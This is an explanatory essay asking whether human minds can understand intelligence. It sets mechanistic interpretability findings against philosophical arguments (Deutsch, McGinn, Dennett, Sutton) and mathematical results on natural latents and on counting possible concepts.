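# Can Human Minds Understand Intelligence? Neural Networks Read as Converging Architecture or as Alien Structure

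## What it means to call intelligence illegible

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by multiplying and adding very large sets of numbers. Such networks write essays and software, play Go better than any person and predict the shapes of proteins. An automatic training process sets the numbers inside a network. Nobody designed the resulting computations, and researchers can so far explain only part of them.

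The effort to explain neural networks bears on an older question, whether human minds can understand intelligence. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) tied the answer to forecasts, such as whether human-level AI would arrive through a conceptual breakthrough or through the slow accumulation of hardware and special-case hacks. Much of the evidence now comes from inside trained networks. Some people see different systems converging on a common architecture of intelligence that humans can learn to read. Others see structure foreign to human thought and take it as evidence of a limit on human comprehension.

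### Trained rather than written

A conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, Dario Amodei observes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that is because a programmer put that function there. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was conventional in this sense. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It.

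Developers make a language model differently. They fix an architecture, meaning the arrangement of multiplications and additions, and start the numbers in it, called weights, at random values. Then they feed it text and have it predict the next word. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. A loss function turns that into a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is 1.61. A procedure called backpropagation works out how the penalty would change if each weight changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step downhill:

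new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the penalty, w is the weight and η sets the size of the step. After the step, "Paris" might get a probability of 0.25, which lowers the penalty to 1.39. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and no one specifies how the model should store a fact about France.

The procedure for training a neural network is well understood, but the trained network is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often program backpropagation themselves. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," write Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the learning mechanism leaves it unclear how a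 network came to learn what it did, and suggests that the complexity of the process may be the reason.

Researchers also have every weight of the networks they study, at least when they work with their own models or published ones. They can repeat any experiment exactly and change any number at any moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such a researcher to a physicist who could see and move each atom at will. They describe what is still missing using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical or arithmetical operations that carry it out. Having the weights gives researchers complete knowledge of the operations but does not reveal the algorithm.

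A correct account of how something works may not help a person understand it. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and a correct account in terms of quantum fields would be useless to them. Scientists have also mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) notes that the map has not been enough for a meaningful understanding of the animal.

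*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Running the network to get its output doesn't count, because that takes no knowledge of the mechanisms. On this definition, understanding comes in degrees, and people can test it.

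### A working vocabulary

Weights stay the same from one input to the next. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a particular input, so "The sky is blue" produces different activations from "Bonjour".

A *representation* is a pattern of activations that tracks some property of the input and that later computation uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron, a single unit of the network, whose activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. This correlation alone does not make the activation a representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, paraphrasing criteria from Jacqueline Harding's work on language processing, add that removing the information must make the network worse at its task, and that inserting the pattern where it does not belong must cause a predictable mistake, such as treating a red thing as blue.

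A *feature* is a single property that a network represents, such as "this text is French". Barez and colleagues reserve the word for representations that match a human-interpretable concept. That definition is convenient in the laboratory, but it rules out illegible features by definition, so this debate needs the broader sense. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Much research rests on the hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Much research also relies on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features from a long list.

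A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one step or task. Amodei reports that when a user asks one of Anthropic's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. In one demonstration, researchers at the lab Transluce asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activity came from parts of the network that usually respond to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. *If Anyone Builds It* describes this work with admiration but adds that the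 same bug in a five-line conventional program would have been trivial to fix.

### Two readings, three questions

On the convergence reading, networks trained separately on text and images from the same world encounter the same regularities, and there may be only a few efficient ways to capture them. Independent networks should then learn the same features and circuits, a claim called universality, and an explanation of one network should carry over to others. People live in that world too, so they should already know, or be able to learn, many of the shared features. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the general reason for hope behind this reading. It argues that AI systems work too consistently across too many domains for their success to be chance, so their success has reasons that can be discovered.

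The alien-structure reading starts from how networks are trained. The loss function rewards correct predictions, whether or not anyone can follow how the network reaches them. Even Amodei, who expects interpretability to succeed, writes that AI models "are not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". Some networks can do things no person can, such as predict a protein's structure from its sequence. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a clear sign that humans and AI use different representational processes. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues go further and argue that a language model may use distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. Ramón Alvarado and Paul Humphreys had already asked whether some representations are "permanently unknowable" in a 2017 paper, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based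 Science* (2026).

Each reading combines answers to three questions: whether a structure recurs across systems, whether anyone can state it briefly, and whether people have, or can acquire, the concepts to state it.

How short a description can be and whether a reader has the concepts to understand it are separate questions. A telephone directory has no short summary, but anyone can read it. A zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but much harder to read, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who tie understanding closely to compression, do not equate the two. The questions are still related, because the length of a description depends on the words available. Hewitt and colleagues ask the reader to imagine not having the word "house" and having to describe one every time. Learning a new concept may reduce a ten-page explanation to a sentence.

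A structure is legible if people could understand it, given time, tools and good explanations. It can be illegible because it is too long or because it relies on foreign concepts. Whether it recurs is a separate question, so there are four possible combinations of legibility and recurrence. People usually state the converging-architecture reading as the claim that the structure is both legible and recurrent, and the alien-structure reading as the claim that it is neither.

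| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared across systems** | The convergence reading: common features and circuits that people can learn | Several networks rely on the same pattern, and people cannot make sense of it |
| **Idiosyncratic** | One network has a mechanism that others lack, and it is easy to read | The alien-structure reading: each network has its own structure, foreign to human thought |

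There are plausible examples for both of the remaining cells. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the network gives a wrong answer. The same altered picture often misleads other networks with different architectures and separately sampled training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to patterns in the data that predict the label but are brittle, and that separate classifiers both learn. If that is right, networks can converge on patterns that people do not see. Pierucci and colleagues make the more general point that two independently trained systems could share a distinction with no adequate human description. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that the brittle patterns are entangled with robust ones, and argues that they may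 be more interpretable than they appear.

Features that appear exclusive to one model can still be easy for people to understand. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models, and reserved part of the list for features that help to reconstruct only one model's activations. In Llama's part they found a feature for American exceptionalism, and in Qwen's a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening the first made Llama assert American superiority, and adjusting the second turned censorship in Qwen's answers on and off. It is less certain that these features are exclusive to one model. In tests on artificial data, where the right answer was known, the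 method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than its rivals but usually also produced more false positives, some of them concepts that both models shared.

So a finding of convergence does not establish legibility, and a finding of difference does not establish alienness.

### Which intelligence, and illegible to whom

"Intelligence is illegible" can mean that no general principles of intelligence are open to human understanding, or only that a particular trained network is a mess. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with fire. Chemists understand what fire is and why it happens, even though no two logs burn alike and perhaps nobody will ever predict which splinter becomes the first ember to float away. The essay grants that a large language model may have no complete short description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could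 sit in a thousand different places for a thousand contingent reasons, but it still holds that intelligence can be understood in principle.

Deep Blue is some evidence that intelligence can be legible, because it played chess at a superhuman level and its builders understood all of it, but chess is a narrow domain. To conclude from messy networks that intelligence itself is illegible, a defender of the alien-structure reading must also assume that any broadly capable mind has to be messy in this way, and the messiness of present models cannot establish this. Conversely, intelligence could be legible even if particular networks are not, since a satisfying general theory of learning could leave the role of most weights in a given model unexplained.

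The other ambiguity concerns the word "cannot". Humphreys, in a 2009 analysis that *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes up, called a system opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all the elements that matter. This opacity can be temporary. He called it essential when the agent could not know them in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Even essential opacity is therefore a weaker claim than that the human mind could never understand the system, with any tools. Most of what happens inside a large model is still illegible in practice, meaning that it is not understood with present methods. Whether it is illegible in principle is a separate, harder question.

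The term *alien concept* belongs to the claim that intelligence is illegible in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as a concept that matters to a model's computation and that people cannot come to understand. They distinguish it from machine concepts that are merely new to people, who could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Hewitt and colleagues use the word more loosely when they describe chess ideas from the program AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable". Four top grandmasters managed to learn those ideas, so they are not alien under the strict definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are important to a model's behaviour.

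### What would count as evidence

A readable feature in a single network is weak evidence for convergence, because other networks may lack it and the search may have guaranteed its readability. Many methods begin with a human category, such as sentiment or refusal, and look for what corresponds to it inside the model. Pierucci and colleagues compare the result to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe shows no sign of other civilisations. The space of possible representations is huge, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, perhaps because they look for them. Methods that start without labels only partly avoid this problem. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) stresses that people grouped the features in Anthropic's circuit diagrams by hand and supplied the concepts that make the diagrams readable.

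Better evidence would be finding the same circuit in networks with different architectures and training data, using a method that did not presuppose it, and explaining the circuit well enough to predict behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues judge that there is reasonable support for recurring algorithms and computational patterns, but less for the stronger claim that internal representations converge on one form, partly because the usual measures of similarity have proved fragile. Strong evidence for the human half of the convergence reading would be people learning a concept from a machine that they did not have before, and then using it correctly on new cases.

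A list of things nobody has explained yet is not enough to support the alien-structure reading. Pierucci and colleagues would look for an internal structure that researchers can locate repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and for which every available description remains poor or unstable. Finding one would show that researchers can locate and manipulate a structure without knowing what it means. It would not count as an alien concept unless serious attempts to teach it had also failed. Even those failures would not prove the concept unlearnable, because a better teacher might succeed.

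## Arguments about whether human minds can understand intelligence in principle

Some writers have tried to answer the question by argument rather than experiment. Their arguments are hard to compare because some are about the general principles of intelligence, others are about the contents of a trained network, and the best-known argument for pessimism is about consciousness.

### Four reasons for optimism

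Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, still think that people could come to understand intelligence. They give four reasons on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book.

One argument that human minds can understand intelligence is that past claims that some phenomenon would stay mysterious forever have a poor record. Many scientists and philosophers once believed that physics and chemistry could never account for life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting a "vital principle" beyond the known forces. Yudkowsky and Soares find it more arrogant than humble to predict that scientists a million years from now will understand little more about intelligence than scientists did in 2025.

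This record is weaker evidence than it looks. A discovery can refute the claim that people will never understand something, but no run of failures can confirm it, since the discovery might still come. Apart from limits that mathematicians can prove, all the settled claims will therefore be refuted ones, even if many of the open ones are true. Kelvin wrongly believed that life involved something beyond ordinary physics, but a person can hold that intelligence is entirely physical and still doubt that humans are equipped to understand it. The success of biochemistry is little evidence against that view. Still, the history does show that early confusion in a science is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

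Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that regularities in intelligence suggest there are general principles to understand. They compare intelligence to fire, which burned in similar ways in many places, a clue that a single process lay behind it. Last week's winning lottery numbers offer no such clue, because there is nothing behind them to understand. In the case of intelligence, roughly the same genes gave people brains that could chip handaxes and, much later, build nuclear reactors. If each skill had needed its own specialised brain area, neuroscientists would have had reason to suspect that intelligence has no general principles.

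Regularity shows that there is something to find, but not that humans can find it. A dog can see fire behave the same way every evening without coming any closer to understanding its chemistry. The toolmaker and the nuclear engineer also share the ability to learn but have learned very different things, so the argument supports the existence of general principles of learning more than it supports a simple account of what any one mind has learned.

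The third reason concerns a gap in what scientists know about people. Neuroscientists can describe single neurons in detail, and anyone can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but scientists know very little about how the two levels connect. Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to fill the gap because it evidently contains structure. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke, word for word, which suggests a calculation that small changes in circumstances do not disturb.

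Neither example shows that anyone could write the structure down. Mothers mostly cannot explain how they predict their children, and their brains are much like their children's, an advantage nobody has when predicting a neural network. Repetition doesn't show that the structure is simple either, because a network run twice on the same input with the same settings gives the same result however convoluted its computations are. The joke is better evidence than exact repetition only because it persists through small changes.

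Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the progress that researchers have already made. "My neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations for electricity, yet scientists rightly prefer the equations. Information theory explains why by measuring the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. The Solomonoff prior, a formal version of this idea, gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Maxwell's equations fit into a short program, while a program for a witch would have to specify a mind and its powers. The witch has another fault, which the likelihood ratio exposes:

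P(evidence | hypothesis A) / P(evidence | hypothesis B)

A witch could have done anything, so the witch hypothesis makes no particular outcome probable.

These answers address questions that once seemed unanswerable, but they describe ideal reasoning. They belong to the top of Marr's three levels, which concerns the goal of a computation, and don't establish which algorithm a brain or a language model uses to approximate that ideal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand even after decades of study.

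### Universal explainers

None of this shows that the human mind can do the rest of the task. The physicist David Deutsch makes an argument that, if correct, would show it: people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if brains fall short only in speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he considers whether other minds might have special hardware for concepts that humans lack, and says that the same argument rules this out.

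The idea is modeled on the theory of computation, a field to which Deutsch made major and lasting contributions, according to Barnum's (2012) review of *The Beginning of Infinity*. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can do the same by carrying out the steps one at a time. In that sense, a person could carry out any computation that a neural network performs.

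The condition about time matters a great deal. A language model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions to predict one word. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would take about 500 years. A computer can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but the person would not have followed the steps.

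Finishing the arithmetic would not amount to understanding either. A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the point with the Ackermann function, which three short rules define:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The Ackermann function grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits and A(5, 5) is far too large to write out. With an infinite notebook and unlimited time, the commenter could probably compute A(5, 5), but would still have little grasp of the result. People can also understand things without computing them, by relating them to other things they know. Mathematicians know how fast the function grows, although they will never see most of its values. Computing something is therefore a separate ability from understanding it, and the comparison with universal computers shows only that people can compute.

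Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Deutsch's idea to neural networks and present it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. The strong version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if the intelligence and its implicit knowledge fall within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and good, concise explanations.

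Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the complexity class to later work, and until someone defines it, the principle has little content. If the class included only intelligences simple enough for people to explain, the principle would be true by definition. A network whose behaviour had no concise explanation could also be a counterexample to the principle, even if it contained no foreign concepts.

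Mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a convincing case against the weak version should make researchers in the field consider changing direction. Even if it is true, it may not be enough for every purpose. An engineer checking a model for safety may care most about rare behaviour, which could fall in the part nobody has explained.

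### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds have fixed limits. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Most closure is relative to a kind of mind. For example, humans can solve elementary arithmetic problems that armadillos cannot. A problem would be absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. An alien concept in a neural network would be a case of relative closure.

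Vlerick and Boudry (2017) summarise the pessimists' biological argument for cognitive closure, which is that human brains evolved to deal with problems in their immediate surroundings, so there is no reason to expect them to reach every truth about the universe. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* points out that brains did not evolve to discover their own origins either, yet people discovered them. This shows that brains can solve problems they did not evolve to solve, but it doesn't show that this ability has no limit.

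McGinn's main argument is narrower. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and asks how people could ever form a concept of it. Introspection shows them experience but not how it depends on the brain. Looking at the brain reveals only things in space, and it seems to him that no arrangement of such things explains why there is experience. Scientists do infer things they cannot observe, as they did with molecules. But McGinn thinks that they introduce new concepts only to explain their data, and that explaining physical data about the brain never requires the concept that would explain consciousness. He concludes that people can never form this concept, and that larger brains would not help if they formed concepts in the same way.

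Little of this applies to intelligence. McGinn's obstacle is relating private experience to a brain that anyone can observe, whereas researchers can inspect both a neural network's behaviour and the numbers inside it. McGinn himself writes that people are good at explaining actions through beliefs and desires and have some understanding of how language works, although he considers both more advanced products of evolution than consciousness.

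However, the philosopher Jerry Fodor reports in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books) that McGinn later extended his pessimism from consciousness to intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Intentionality is closer to intelligence than consciousness is, but researchers can test whether a pattern of activations is a representation without first explaining how matter can be about anything.

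Dennett (1991) attacked the general idea of closure in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of the same book. He wrote that unaided brains are probably incapable of long division, but that people have pencils, blackboards, computers and, above all, language. He also rejected the comparison with animals, because a monkey that cannot understand electrons cannot understand questions about them either, and so is never baffled. He argued that to make a convincing case, McGinn would need an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

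Dennett had another argument, aimed at Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had both praised the human ability to parse infinitely many grammatical sentences. If people can understand all of these, he asked, why couldn't they understand the ones that state the solution? But a grammatical sentence can have a million clauses or use words for concepts the reader does not have.

*The end of science?* (2020) takes the point about tools further, arguing that people can combine mind-extending devices in endless ways, so anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should show that no combination would help. Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody can survey every future tool. A pessimist could just as fairly ask for proof that some combination will always succeed.

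Dennett's own test is more useful, and neural networks allow something close to it. Pierucci and colleagues would look for structures that researchers can locate and alter but not describe. Researchers could ask a clear question about such a structure that nobody can answer. If well-equipped people worked on it for decades and failed, their failure would be roughly the kind of evidence Dennett wanted.

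### Known parts, unknown algorithms

In philosophy, *mysterianism* is the belief that people cannot understand the mind. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, regard its extension to machines as mysticism. They argue that people know the mechanism of neural networks because people designed and built them. People also know what the networks are for, and which mapping from inputs to outputs they are trained to approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, and experts understand those. Guest and colleagues believe that talk of mystery mainly helps to sell AI. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, likewise calls language models complex but not inherently mysterious, because they work by statistically predicting text.

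They are right that unpredictability does not by itself show a lack of understanding. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, but physicists know its equations. The problem is their use of the word "mechanism". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism consists of parts, their operations and the organisation through which they perform a function. Engineers choose a network's parts and basic operations, but training produces the organisation.

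*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle questions about a model's causal mechanisms by describing the model as next-word prediction or matrix multiplication. A reply to Guest and colleagues on the blog kripken places the gap in understanding at the algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels, and uses a chess program to show why that level matters. Someone who wants to beat the program knows its purpose and may even have its code, but it would help far more to know that the program calculates only three moves ahead and so will miss a threat that takes four.

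Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one unit of a network should not imply understanding thousands. One unit works roughly like logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs several inputs to estimate a probability. kripken answers that a single unit can compute very little, while a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Physicists likewise knew how individual gas particles move and collide, but still learned a great deal from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave.

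Guest and colleagues do concede that people do not understand the data that a network stores in compressed form. The writer Ted Chiang, whom kripken quotes, suggests that the best way to compress a file containing a million worked sums would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. Asking how a network compresses its data then means asking which algorithms it has learned, so the concession covers more than stored data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still calls interpretation an unsolved problem for networks with billions of parameters.

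### Complexity without mystery

Those algorithms might contain nothing mysterious and still be too long for anyone to take in. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in what people knew about the subject, and each time systems that relied on large amounts of computation overtook theirs. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. They should build in only general methods, chiefly search and learning, that can discover such things.

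Sutton's advice is about how to build AI. The history shows that hand-written knowledge makes for weaker systems, but it does not settle whether people can explain what the stronger systems have learned. A machine does not have to think as people do for them to understand it. Sutton treats Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as a defeat for researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess, yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite Deep Blue as an AI that people fully understand.

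Sutton also places the complexity in the outside world. If he is right, capable systems that learn from the same world must all capture much of the same complexity, which fits the convergence reading better than the idea that every network has its own foreign structure. He claims that familiar things such as space and objects have no short account, but he does not suggest that people lack the concepts for them. He also does not extend the claim to the methods of learning, which a textbook can state in a few pages.

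Even where the world does have a short description, a network that learns about it may not. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a small demonstration. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 24 units to reproduce a landscape whose height at each point follows from one formula:

f(x, y) = 0.5 cos x cos y + 2 exp(−(x² + y²)/1.5) − exp(−((x − 1.5)² + (y − 1.5)²)/0.5)

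Each hidden unit computed max(0, z), which is zero when z is negative and z otherwise. A network of such units can produce only flat pieces joined at their edges, each given by A·x + b with its own A and b for that region of the input. After training on 262,144 sample points, the network approximated the smooth landscape with many facets. The formula for the landscape fits on one line, but describing the network literally would require listing the facets.

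Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis generalises from examples like this. It holds that deep learning systems often capture real regularities, but usually in fragments that are each reliable over a limited range, with few unifying principles. In the landscape example, anyone who has the formula can say in a sentence what all the facets jointly approximate, but people lack this shortcut when they have no formula to compare with the network.

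The hypothesis also allows for exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb, and in at least some cases learn genuine algorithms. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out which it has done.

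## What mathematics shows about shared concepts and limits on explanation

A theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, so mathematicians can settle some versions of the question that philosophers have to leave open. It is then hard to tell whether brains and trained networks meet those assumptions. One theorem gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept, which supports the convergence reading. Several other results limit what can be explained, though most of them apply to machines as much as to people.

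### When two minds must share a concept

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that two models of the world can make exactly the same testable predictions and still use entirely different internal structures. Matching predictions therefore don't guarantee shared concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which such models must share at least some concepts.

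They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. Each explains the observations with a *latent variable*, written Λ, a quantity the reasoner infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice's latent may be quite different from Bob's. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

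The mediation condition is that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ to someone who already knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A mediating latent contains all the information the two parts share, and a redundant latent contains only information they share. Few interesting quantities meet both conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of their results that allow small errors, measured in bits.

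A coin shows how this works. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, which happens to be 0.7. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the other 500. To a person who doesn't know the bias, 352 heads in the first half are a good reason to expect about 350 in the second. A person who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias mediates. Each half also gives a good estimate of the bias, with a typical error of

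√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

If the second half contains 345 heads, the two estimates are 0.704 and 0.690. The bias is therefore approximately redundant as well.

No number of flips determines the bias exactly, so only a rounded version can be close to redundant in the strict sense. Both estimates above are 0.7 when rounded to the nearest tenth, but if the coin's bias were 0.65, one half of the flips would often give 0.6 and the other 0.7. Coarser rounding makes such disagreements rarer, but it also discards more of what the halves have in common, so the rounded bias becomes a worse mediator. The result also depends on how the observer divides the data. A single flip gives almost no information about the bias, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations, as with two sets of 500 rolls of a die.

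Their main theorem gives a condition for translating one person's latent into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. Bob's latent mediates, so it must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent is redundant, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Nothing weaker than a natural latent would be enough, because Bob could use the whole record of X₁ as his latent. This mediates, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once he knows X₁. He could equally use X₂. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, Alice must be able to compute hers from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

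Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone who has seen one batch can usually tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the other. Their average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the bias must then leave at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

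### From the theorem to the natural abstraction hypothesis

The guarantee runs in one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is a neural network, a natural concept of hers must be recoverable from his latent, but his latent could contain much that has no equivalent in her mind. Each latent can be computed from the other only if both are natural. "Computed" means only that the information is present, and the function that extracts it could be enormously complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

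The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Alice and Bob must divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each latent must account for the whole connection between the two parts. They must also make the same predictions about those parts, though they may disagree about everything else. A network that predicts protein structures better than any person does not meet this last assumption, so the theorem does not apply in the cases where alien concepts seem most likely.

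Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if each part alone determines the value of some quantity and the parts are independent given that value. The heights of a parent and an adult child are correlated, for example, but neither height alone determines the genes and upbringing that connect them.

Wentworth also defends the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a much bolder claim that the world is full of natural latents, that many ordinary human concepts correspond to them, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. This is an empirical claim and does not follow from the theorem. The best example for the hypothesis is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of well-separated chunks are almost independent.

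Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to expect more cases like this. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a new word could refer to. A system that can pass on little information will tend to keep the smallest summary that still connects one part of the world to another, and a natural latent, where one exists, is that summary. A system that must cope with faulty inputs will tend to track whatever many of its inputs repeat, which again favours natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, that capable models converge on a common representation of reality.

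These are reasons to look for natural latents, but they don't prove that natural latents are common. A gas at equilibrium is unusually uniform, and nobody has shown that concepts like irony or justice are natural latents in the way temperature is.

### Counting possible concepts

Pierucci and colleagues begin instead with the number of distinctions a network could make. They define a property of a network as any set of its possible internal states. The states in which the model is representing Paris form one such set, and so does an arbitrary selection of states with nothing in common.

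If activations are real numbers, a network has infinitely many possible states. Each property of the network corresponds to a subset of those states. Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more subsets than members, so there are more properties than states, and too many to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. But every description is a finite string of symbols, and anyone could in principle list all such strings, starting with the shortest. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no description.

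Real computers store activations with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of states, and a network with N states has 2^N properties. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Every property can be described by a row of 1,024 zeros and ones that records which states have it, but hardly any property has a much shorter description. There are fewer than 2^1004 strings of zeros and ones with under 1,004 digits, so fewer than one property in a million has a description at least 21 digits shorter than the full row. The full row for ten units would fit on a page, but for a hundred units it would have about 10^30 entries.

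None of this shows which properties a trained network uses. Books are readable even though most strings of letters are gibberish, because writers do not choose letters at random. Training does not choose properties at random either, and a network can use only the properties that it can compute. For example, a single unit might take a weighted sum of the ten on-off units and switch on if the total passes a threshold. Across all possible weights and thresholds, such units can pick out fewer than 2^100 of the 2^1024 properties, and each of these has a short description made up of ten weights and a threshold. A larger network can pick out many more properties, but its weights are always a complete description of what it computes. That description may be too long for people to understand, and they have to examine the network to find out whether a shorter one exists.

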